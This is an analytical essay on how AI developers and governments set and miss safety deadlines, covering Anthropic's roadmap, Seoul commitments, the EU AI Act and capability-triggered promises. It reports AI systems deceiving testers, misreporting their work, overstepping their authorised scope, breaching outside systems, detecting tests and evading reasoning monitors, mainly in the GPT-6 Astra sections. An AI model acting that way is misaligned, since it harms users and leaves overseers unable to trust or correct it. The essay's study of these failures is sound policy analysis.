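Until 29 July, the main text of Anthropic's roadmap gave 15 September as the target for phase 1. Anthropic then changed the date to 30 September and called the earlier one a typing error. Readers can check this explanation only because old versions of the roadmap are archived. The May version already gave 30 September in its list of updates, so it is credible that the change was a correction rather than an extension.

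The alignment goal concerned Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of the character and principles it wants its models to have. The company promised to keep the public version up to date, check samples of its training data against it, and test its models' behaviour more thoroughly. The first promise originally gave Anthropic 90 days from "relevant internal updates" to revise the public constitution. In July, Anthropic reworded it so that the 90 days run from the deployment of a model trained on the new version.

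This rewording, which Anthropic called a clarification, can move the publication deadline considerably. Suppose the company changes its constitution on 1 January and deploys a model trained on the new version on 1 April. Under the old wording, read literally, the period for publishing the change starts on 1 January and ends on 1 April. Under the new wording, it starts at deployment and ends on 30 June. If training runs five weeks late, the new deadline also moves five weeks later, while the old one would have stayed at 1 April.

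Anthropic retired the alignment goal on 19 October, 18 days after its target date. The company had kept the constitution public and used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its assessments. It had also tested its methods on models trained to misbehave, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It had stopped routinely checking training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a later check on another sample also found nothing.

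It can be sensible to stop a redundant check so that staff can do more useful work. But this check was meant to catch egregious faults, which ought to be rare, and a few clean samples are weak evidence that there are none. The shortfall in testing is harder to defend. Anthropic had expressed high confidence in the parts of its assessments that didn't depend on interpretability and only moderate confidence in the parts that did, yet it delivered the interpretability work and fell short on testing. As with the students who misjudged their theses, the familiar part of the work overran, though this is only a single case.

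The alignment section of the roadmap now has no target date. Anthropic kept the 90-day rule and said it was reflecting on which goals would be most effective. The loss of the target date may be the most important change in the record, since alignment is one of the four areas in which the company says it must improve quickly.

### Red-teaming three months early

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic pays bug bounties to outsiders who find ways past the classifiers that block dangerous requests. In February it set a goal of building an internal red-teaming method, probably automated, that would find at least as much as all the bounty hunters combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding because this was a research problem.

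Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September 2026. It matched the system's best attack against the best human submission in 24 contests, one for each combination of eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers. Anthropic reports that the system won 23 and drew one, and that it needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

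Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 24 contests aren't independent, because the same questions recur, but with only one draw, the system won at least two of the three contests on every question. If it had been no better than the best human, its chance of coming out ahead on all eight questions would have been about 1 in 256.

It is less clear whether Anthropic met the whole goal. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic describes covers only biological ones. The best human submission is also an imperfect measure of what hundreds of people can do together, because they may find many different kinds of attack even if no single attack beats the machine's best. Anthropic plans to publish more detail, which might resolve both points.

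Of the goals Anthropic has completed, this one probably improved protection the most. If a round of attacks takes two days, testers with a three-week evaluation window could fit in up to ten rounds and repair the classifiers between them, whereas they might not finish one round with human bounty hunters. The deadline doesn't deserve much of the credit, though, because the work finished 87 days early and the date can't have been pressing.

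### The company as its own examiner

Anthropic sets these goals and judges whether it has met them. It published no verdict on the goals due on 30 September and 1 October until 19 October. It redacts parts of the roadmap to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. The complete version is available to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Employees are therefore better placed than the public to notice a missed goal, which suits a roadmap meant to coordinate departments.

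The blogger thezvi argues that, for outsiders, the point of the old policy's safety levels was to bind Anthropic, or at least make it admit to breaking its word. The roadmap doesn't bind the company, which can change any goal, but it has led Anthropic to admit that its alignment testing fell short and that it had neglected physical controls. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering either. A company grading itself more generously would have marked both goals as complete without mentioning these problems.

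### How many companies met the Seoul deadline

Twenty companies eventually shared the Seoul promise's deadline, so it is the closest thing to a comparative test. The first sixteen had almost nine months to publish a safety framework before the French summit opened on 10 February 2025.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen companies just after the deadline and found that ten, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to fulfil at least one part of the promise. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, divides the Midas results into six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short. By that count, 38% met the deadline in full and 63% met it at least in part.

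Companies that published on time didn't necessarily publish good frameworks. The Midas Project gave its highest grade, a B−, to Anthropic and found every company's risk thresholds vague. The grades are one group's judgement of quality, so they are less reliable than a count of which companies published anything.

The four later signatories joined three days before the summit opened. MLex (2025) names them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. Nobody could write a serious framework from scratch in three days, so the deadline was unrealistic for any company that hadn't already started. A later date for late signatories would have been more sensible.

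*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight companies still had no framework nine months after the deadline, including all three Chinese signatories. Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty and, once the summit had passed, had no later deadline to meet.

The deadline probably still had some effect. More than half of the companies that had published or announced frameworks by November 2025 had done so that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). This fits the idea that the summit spurred companies to act, though the figure doesn't separate frameworks that came out before the summit from those that came out after it.

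### xAI's three months

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft, and then set itself a second deadline. In the draft, xAI (2025) said it planned to release an updated version "within three months", which from the start of the summit meant 10 May 2025. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes a TechCrunch report that the company missed this self-imposed deadline, as The Midas Project had noticed. The draft's file name carries the date 20 February, so a generous reader could allow until 20 May, but xAI missed that as well.

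The new framework is dated 20 August 2025, 102 days after 10 May. xAI expected the work to take three months, but it took more than six.

In July, between the missed date and the new framework, xAI released its Grok 4 model, and Fortune (2025) reported that it had no safety report. Publishing the framework by 10 May might not have prevented this. The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", and xAI may already have been developing Grok 4 in February. If the final version had kept that exemption, it might not have covered Grok 4.

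The delayed final version was firmer than the draft in some ways. The draft's limits were placeholders, written as "X%" with an example beside each. Under the final version, xAI (2025) may deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and lies less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. The final version also dropped the exemption for models already in development.

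In other ways, the final framework is narrower than the draft. The draft gave example limits for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, including two on hacking, and for several measures of whether a model seeks power or resists correction. The final version sets no limits for any of these, though xAI says it plans to add more. xAI kept its promise late, and the framework it published would restrain only a fairly bad model. The limit on lying is 50%, the same figure the draft gave as an example, so a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

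### OpenAI's four years

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, and pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured as of that July.

The team lasted about ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Press reports that month, citing people familiar with the matter, said the team had never received anything close to 20%.

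The four-year deadline falls in July 2027, so OpenAI abandoned the arrangement long before it could have missed it. A deadline that distant provides almost no check in the meantime. If OpenAI had promised the team a stated amount of computing power by the end of 2023 and reported whether it had delivered, the shortage would have become public while the team still existed.

The 20% was also less generous than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. As a company grows, a pledge fixed this way becomes a smaller share of its computing power, even if the company honours the pledge in full. If a company with 100 units of computing power pledges 20 to safety and its total triples every year, it will have 2,700 units after three years, and the 20 units will be less than 1% of that.

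### Whether law makes a date firmer

All these companies could abandon a date without breaking any law, but the European Union's AI Act sets its dates in legislation. The act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Many of them apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in recruitment, education and border control, and systems that form part of products such as lifts and toys. These rules mostly concern particular uses of AI and affect frontier models only indirectly, but legislators faced the familiar problem of essential preparation running late while the date stayed fixed.

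The technical standards, which turn broad legal duties into procedures a company can follow, were not ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the rules were postponed partly so that companies would have these standards before the duties began. The law firm Pinsent Masons similarly says the delay gives policymakers more time to write standards, tools and guidelines. The dates for the rules went through three versions.

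| Type of system | Original date | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Adopted, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

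FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* describes the proposal to tie the rules' start date to the availability of standards as a conditional approach. The rules for stand-alone systems would have begun in July 2027 if the Commission had confirmed in January that the standards were ready, and on 2 December if the standards had still been unfinished in October.

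Linking the rules' start date to the standards was appealing because nobody would have to follow rules before the means of following them existed. But companies help to write European standards, and some would have gained by working slowly, though the final date limited how much. The conditional date would also have made planning difficult, because a company wouldn't know when its duties began until about six months beforehand.

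The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a version in May 2026 after failing to agree in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They kept the Commission's final dates but dropped the link to the standards being ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the two new dates in the amended act. Companies gained certainty, but the rules will begin on the latest dates the Commission had proposed, even if the standards are ready a year early.

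For stand-alone systems, these duties now start 40 months after the act entered into force, instead of 24. The law that made this change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the original deadline.

The EU's legal date was harder to postpone than a company's. The Commission had to make a public proposal and two institutions had to agree on it, which took eight months. If the talks had failed again, the duties would have begun on 2 August. Anthropic, by contrast, postponed its security study by 138 days with one paragraph on its website. The European changes also made the law stricter in some ways. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibited uses of AI and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office alongside the delays.

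The late change may lead companies to take the next deadline, in December 2027, less seriously. Those that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained little by it, while those that waited, expecting a postponement, saved the expense.

### An American deadline met in private

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable AI models. The framework would let developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the due date as 1 August, a Saturday.

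On the following Monday a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, more than a month later.

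Some evidence supports the official's statement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline, and officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August, so it existed within three days of the due date. The only evidence that it was finished on 1 August is the official's statement. The order doesn't require the government to publish the framework, so keeping it private broke no promise, but it removed the main advantage of having a date.

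Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it does not clearly define either. During the government's review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That makes the tests more relevant to the finished product, but it puts the review near the end of the project, where earlier delays have the greatest effect. Since the order allows access for "up to 30 days", a developer that finishes training late could offer a shorter period.

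The executive order is also less binding than the European act. It creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so no company or citizen could have used it to sue over a missed deadline. It rules out using its testing provisions to create compulsory licences, and developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short, and finishing the framework on time would not prevent these problems.

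### If the security upgrade slips too

Suppose the hypothetical developer's security team also falls behind and finishes its upgrade in week 34 instead of week 28. Everyone can see that the developer missed its deadline by six weeks. But the promise only set a date for the upgrade and didn't make the launch depend on it, so the developer can still launch in week 28 and leave the model under the old security for its first six weeks on the market.

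Companies could quite plausibly miss the dates they set for safety commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies did worst on protecting model weights.

The weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends, whether or not the model is on sale. The time at risk is therefore the gap between the end of training and the end of the upgrade:

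weeks at risk = 8 + upgrade slippage − training slippage

The 8 is the gap in the original plan.

| Training ends | Upgrade finished | Security promise | Weeks at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 20 | Week 28 | Kept | 8 |
| Week 25 | Week 28 | Kept | 3 |
| Week 25 | Week 34 | Six weeks late | 9 |
| Week 30 | Week 34 | Six weeks late | 4 |

A developer that plans to finish training eight weeks before a promised security upgrade, and keeps to that plan, leaves the weights at risk for those eight weeks. If it finishes training ten weeks late and the upgrade six weeks late, it breaks its promise, but the weights are at risk for only four weeks. Late training leaves less time for safety testing, but when the security upgrade has a fixed date, it also shortens the time the weights are at risk. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run by at least six weeks should shorten that time,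 provided the security work doesn't slip as well.

Anthropic's roadmap also has a deadline that could fall after the danger it is meant to address. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its broadest security goal isn't due until 1 July 2027. If such models arrive in January, the company could meet that goal on time and still go almost six months without some of the protections it wanted.

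The developer might postpone the launch anyway, to avoid the embarrassment of selling a model while its security promise is visibly overdue. To oblige itself to wait, it would have to promise not to launch until the upgrade is finished.

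## Promises due before a release

A promise not to launch until the upgrade is finished would be a release-keyed commitment. When the launch has to wait for the safety work, late training delays the launch without shortening the tests. If the hypothetical developer has promised at least eight weeks of testing and training ends in week 25, it launches in week 33 instead of week 28.

The developer loses five weeks of sales as a result, and often more, because tests can fail. Suppose each round of testing has a 30% chance of finding a fault that takes four weeks to repair, and the developer then repeats the full eight weeks of testing. On average, 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, rounds will fail. Each failure adds 12 weeks, so the average launch is in about week 38. A repair to one behaviour can easily change another, but the developer will be tempted to retest only the repaired part.

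### A stated minimum and someone who can refuse

In many promises of this kind, the developer commits only to testing the model before release, with no minimum testing time. The developer could keep such a promise with eight weeks of tests, three weeks, or a single afternoon.

| Promise | Training ends in week 20 | Week 25 | Week 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release, with launch planned for week 28 | Launch in week 28 after 8 weeks of tests | Launch in week 28 after 3 weeks | Launch in week 30 after almost none |
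| Test for at least eight weeks | Launch in week 28 | Launch in week 33 | Launch in week 38 |

The developer keeps its promise in every cell of the table. Only the stated minimum protects the testers' time.

A minimum testing period also needs a defined start. If the eight weeks start when the testers receive their first checkpoint, in week 21, the developer can launch in week 29, after the testers have had the finished model for only four weeks.

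Even eight full weeks achieve little if nobody has to act on a bad result. Someone has to be able to refuse the launch, preferably someone who isn't also responsible for the launch date. NASA's managers were responsible for the launch date when they judged the foam. In September 2024 OpenAI said that a committee of its board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Refusing is easier when the company has set a pass mark beforehand, because the person refusing can point to a number instead of arguing about how bad is too bad.

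### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer cancelling its own launch. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but on 28 September, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had called off the release. The company confirmed the report.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that it would go beyond a request without checking back for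 directions. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal didn't identify, and that other reports described unsafe attempts to use external tools.

These faults are more dangerous together. If an agent oversteps its task but describes its work accurately, the user can at least try to undo the damage. The model had also become more persistent, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). A persistent agent finishes more jobs but is also more likely to look for a way around a restriction.

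OpenAI was comparing GPT-6.1 with GPT-6 Astra, which it had described on release day as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 could therefore have been worse than GPT-6 Astra on this point and still no worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model customers had been using in the summer.

GPT-6 Astra was hardly a safe baseline, though. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that AISI published a report on GPT-6 Astra on the day of the cancellation. In simulations, the model had carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and had created fake identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI had already released it, so cancelling Astra 6.1 did not address this behaviour.

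### Who decided, and under what pressure

OpenAI seems to have made the decision alone. The Associated Press says that the company's researchers had raised the concerns, but press accounts don't name the person or committee that made the final decision. No regulator took part, which is Jackson's main objection, though he thinks the decision was right. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University similarly called for independent oversight and a way to determine how such decisions are made.

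OpenAI was under a lot of pressure to release the model. Its annual developer conference was due to open the next day with a speech by Altman, and a new model would have been the obvious thing to announce. Some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

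But OpenAI also had strong reasons to hold the model back. Its own tests had found the model deceptive, and a release that week would have been awkward. OpenAI's agents had gained access to an Australian government health portal in June and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Altman had publicly backed a slower pace of AI development, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was expected at a White House meeting on AI the next day.

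A sceptic might add that describing a model as dangerous is good advertising. Jackson expected this objection but doubted it, because investors had been reacting badly to talk about model safety. A more serious doubt is whether OpenAI would still have refused if a rival had been ahead and there had been no recent scandal.

A 2025 case gives some reason to think a developer might delay a release to finish safety work. That July, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's downloadable open-weight model a few days before its planned launch. He said the team needed more time for safety tests and gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI had a special reason for care, since nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded. It released the model on 5 August, a little over two weeks after the planned launch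 week.

### What OpenAI released instead

Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to keep using GPT-6.1's base model (the model produced by pretraining) for later versions of GPT-6. That may be why the Associated Press reported a delay, while others reported that OpenAI had scrapped the model.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. That was 50 days after the cancellation and 17 days after the end of October, the planned release month. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the same day as the model, which is on time for a promise tied to the release.

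GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2, had a related fault. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card and reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had cited inaccurate reporting as one reason for rejecting GPT-6.1. The tests may have been different, and leaving out an obstacle may be a milder fault than whatever GPT-6.1 did. But without a published pass mark and GPT-6.1's scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed or whether OpenAI lowered it.

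The similar scores are also less reassuring because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. Seven weeks is probably enough for that sort of training but may well be too short to find out why the model misled people.

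The refusal still protected people in one sense, because a test result changed what the company did before the public had the model. How much harm it prevented is unknown. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's in London, told the Science Media Centre that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

### Anthropic's pause on general releases

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause has no fixed length and is to last until the company's misuse filters improve, which are meant to block requests for help with things like weapons.

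A condition of this kind remains effective when work runs late. If the work on the filters takes twice as long as Anthropic expects, the pause lasts twice as long, and no deadline ends it early. But "improve" is a matter of degree, and a company that badly wants to launch can find improvement in almost any new version of a filter. Anthropic could use its automated red-teaming system to set a firmer test, by stating beforehand how many successful attacks it would tolerate in, say, a 48-hour run and publishing the count before each launch.

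The pause will have little effect on Anthropic until it has a new frontier model ready to sell, and the company has put off pretraining its next one until January. The pause applies only to general release, so it doesn't by itself stop the company from using a new model internally or offering it to a few customers.

### Reports that arrive after the model

A developer can test a model properly and still publish the results too late to help the people deciding whether to use it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card (Google's term for a system card) about three weeks later. In the meantime, Google said that it had tested the model, that the release was experimental, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

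The model became generally available in June, so by Google's definition of a release, the card came out about two months early. But people had been using the model since March, and by that measure the card was three weeks late. Sixty British parliamentarians took the second view in an open letter in August, which accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They had the better argument, because a model can do the same harm under an "experimental" label. There would have been much less room for dispute if the promise had fallen due on the first day any member of the public could use the model.

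A report can also be published on time and still need correcting. OpenAI amended the alignment section of GPT-6 Astra's system card on 9 September 2026, six days after the release. It clarified which tests it had built after training, and added that a lack of observed failures didn't prove the model was reliable in every setting. OpenAI deserves some credit for recording the change in a public log. But a customer who read the card on release day and decided to trust the model with important work hadn't seen that warning.

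Sometimes the report covers a slightly different product. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 didn't cover the Pro version, for example.

### When an update counts as a new model

Google's safety framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute between Google and The Midas Project over those words.

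On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons at greater length. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap comes from Deep Think using more computation per question. But the update still nearly doubled the previous Deep Think's score of about 45%, which seems clearly to be a material increase.

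The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said it had also done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model from the start. Google described 3.1 Pro in its announcement as the improved core behind Deep Think's recent results, which supports her inference.

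If Google's second reply is accurate, the company kept its promise to test but did not share the results for a week. That is a much smaller failure than launching without tests. But the two replies are hard to reconcile, because a company that had just finished new evaluations would normally mention them when first asked.

California's SB 53 gives a similar rule legal force. Since January 2026 it has required frontier developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The law doesn't define "substantially", so the developer decides first, and the state's attorney general would have to contest that decision afterwards. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers far too small to deter companies of this size.

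xAI found another way round its own rule. A week after it published its 50% limit on lying in August 2025, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act as agents, as coding models often do. The rule had a precise pass mark and still failed, because nobody at xAI was both willing and able to hold the model to it. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% and passed.

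Gallagher concludes from cases like these that safety commitments seem to give way when they conflict with shipping a model. OpenAI's later cancellation of GPT-6.1 is an exception. It is also the only one of these cases in which the company said publicly that a model had failed.

### Tests that take longer than the launch allows

Some useful tests may take longer than a company is willing to allow before a release. In a roadmap goal it has since retired, Anthropic warned that applying interpretability to new frontier models risked extending past their initial release dates. Researchers often have to adapt their tools to a new model's internals before they can study it, and much of that work can't begin until the model exists.

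An eight-week minimum is too short for a test that takes twelve weeks. The hypothetical developer could delay the launch to week 37, launch in week 33 and publish the results a month later, or run a smaller version of the test that finishes in time. A promise that only sets a number of weeks permits all three. If the promise names the tests that must be complete, the company can't launch until the slowest one finishes, which gives it a good reason to leave slow tests off the list.

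Anthropic seems to have finished at least some of this work before its launches. When it retired the goal in October 2026, it said that all its recent system cards included evidence from interpretability. That doesn't show how much the researchers had to leave out, because a system card can include a study that was cut short to meet a launch.

### Use inside the company before release

A promise due before release can extend how long staff use a model before the public does. With the launch fixed in week 28, the hypothetical developer's engineers could use the finished model for three weeks before anyone outside had it, compared with eight weeks under an eight-week minimum. The additional testing protects customers, but it would not stop thieves from stealing the weights in week 26 or an agent from damaging the company's own systems in week 27.

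Cancelling a release leaves the same gap because the company can still have the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding not to sell it. Jain said the company wanted to develop models safely whether they were inside the company or available to users. Jackson notes that outsiders have to trust OpenAI on this, and that its internal models had already been involved in several breaches.

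Under its retired goal, Anthropic would complete an alignment audit, an examination of how a model tends to behave, before publicly launching a significantly more capable model. For internal use, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, "can (and usually will)" allow temporary deployment before the audit is complete. Staff then had to finish the audit and seek a second approval within "a reasonable period of time". Anthropic said its published risk reports would examine these decisions.

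One argument for this arrangement is that some problems show up only when people do real work with a model, and a company's own engineers are well placed to notice them and switch the model off. But Anthropic most clearly promised these later audits for models it was using for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and such a model can do a great deal in a few weeks. A "reasonable period" also sets no date after which the audit is late.

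The table compares the main rules on internal use at Anthropic and OpenAI with California's.

| Rule | What it requires for internal use | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (2026) | A public analysis, if the model could pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed | Within 30 days of that judgement |
| Anthropic's roadmap, until 19 October 2026 | An alignment audit and a second approval | Within a "reasonable period" after use begins |
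| OpenAI's rule for Astra models (2026) | Alignment tests, then a period of restricted use | Before most staff can use the model as a coding agent |
| OpenAI's framework, at the Critical level | Safeguards during development | Whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| SB 53 | A summary for the state of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |

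OpenAI's rules are the strictest on timing because they apply before most use begins. The company has also acted on risks from internal use. In August 2026, as part of its restrictions on Astra, it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that the controls on internal use of GPT-6.2 were similar to those on customer use.

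SB 53 treats a model as deployed only when people outside the company can use it, so the report it requires at release comes too late to address risks from internal use. Instead, large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the people and systems overseeing it. They must also explain how they review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. The law lets each developer decide what these procedures involve. Gallagher says that Anthropic satisfied the law with a separate, much thinner framework that attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels, and kept its more detailed promises in a voluntary policy.

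The summaries that developers send to the state are confidential and follow a calendar schedule. If the hypothetical developer sends one in week 24, a week before its engineers start using the new model, the next is due in week 37. By then the engineers will have been using the model for twelve weeks, and the public for four.

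## Promises triggered by a capability

A capability trigger would have covered those twelve weeks of internal use, because the developer's duty would have begun when the model became dangerous, whether or not anyone outside the company had access to it. Policy researchers call this an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, or stop until it does.

### The case for if-then commitments

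The main advantage of tying a promise to a capability is that nobody has to forecast when the danger will arrive. Suppose the hypothetical developer's model will eventually be able to help with serious cyberattacks. The developer can promise its security upgrade for week 28, or for when the model gains that ability.

| Danger arrives | Upgrade due in week 28 | Upgrade due when the danger arrives |
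|---|---|---|
| Week 15 | 13 weeks without protection | Protected from week 15 |
| Week 25 | 3 weeks without protection | Protected from week 25 |
| Week 35 | Ready 7 weeks early | Protected from week 35 |

The upgrade is due when the dangerous capability appears, even if that is earlier than expected, and the developer can put off the expense until then.

Supporters of if-then commitments made two further arguments in 2023, when an open letter was calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The first was that an if-then commitment specifies the safeguard that would let work resume, while a pause of fixed length doesn't settle what should happen when it ends. The second was that companies are more willing to give up possible future profits than income they already have, so it is easier to get a promise from them before the dangerous model exists.

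The argument for capability-triggered promises depends on abilities growing fairly smoothly, so that tests catch a model when it is worrying but not yet catastrophic. Supporters thought this likely because each generation of models had been fairly predictable from the last. Opponents were less willing to rely on it, and one replied that nobody could confidently put the risk of catastrophe from each tenfold increase in computation below 1%.

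### Growth between tests

Under an if-then commitment, the developer defines a capability threshold, tests models for it, decides whether a model has reached it, and has the safeguard ready. Testing and preparing the safeguard still require a schedule, because models keep improving between tests and while engineers build the safeguard.

Overshoot is how far a model's capability has passed the trigger before a test detects it. If ability doubles at a steady rate, the most it can overshoot is

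growth between tests = 2^(interval ÷ doubling time)

METR's best-known measure of ability is the length of the software tasks a model can complete, which doubled roughly every four months in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, in the worst case, where a model passes the threshold just after a test, it would reach 1.7 times the threshold by the next test if tests are three months apart and 2.8 times if they are six months apart. If the model is equally likely to pass the threshold at any time between tests, the median is 1.3 times the threshold with three-month testing and 1.7 times with six-month testing.

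Progress has probably sped up since then, at least at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. The table applies these figures to the four-month doubling time.

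| Pace compared with 2024–25 | Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1.1 times | 3.6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 1.4 times | 2.9 months | 2.1-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 2 times | 2 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 2.9 times | 1.4 months | 4.5-fold | 20-fold |

The conversion is rough, because METR's new estimate is based on an index of many benchmarks, not on task lengths, and a model that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. Even so, faster progress calls for more frequent testing. A developer whose models improve twice as fast has to test every six weeks to get the protection that testing every three months used to give.

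Frequent tests are of little use if they are too easy. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities because, it said, it did not have enough hard tasks ready. It still thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview, and used its own tests of the model as supporting evidence.

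### The time it takes to build a safeguard

If the upgrade takes ten weeks to build, the hypothetical developer can have it in place in week 15 only if engineers start in week 5. Nobody knows then when the danger will arrive, so the developer needs a forecast. Without one, it has to stop work for ten weeks when the test comes back positive, or carry on without the protection.

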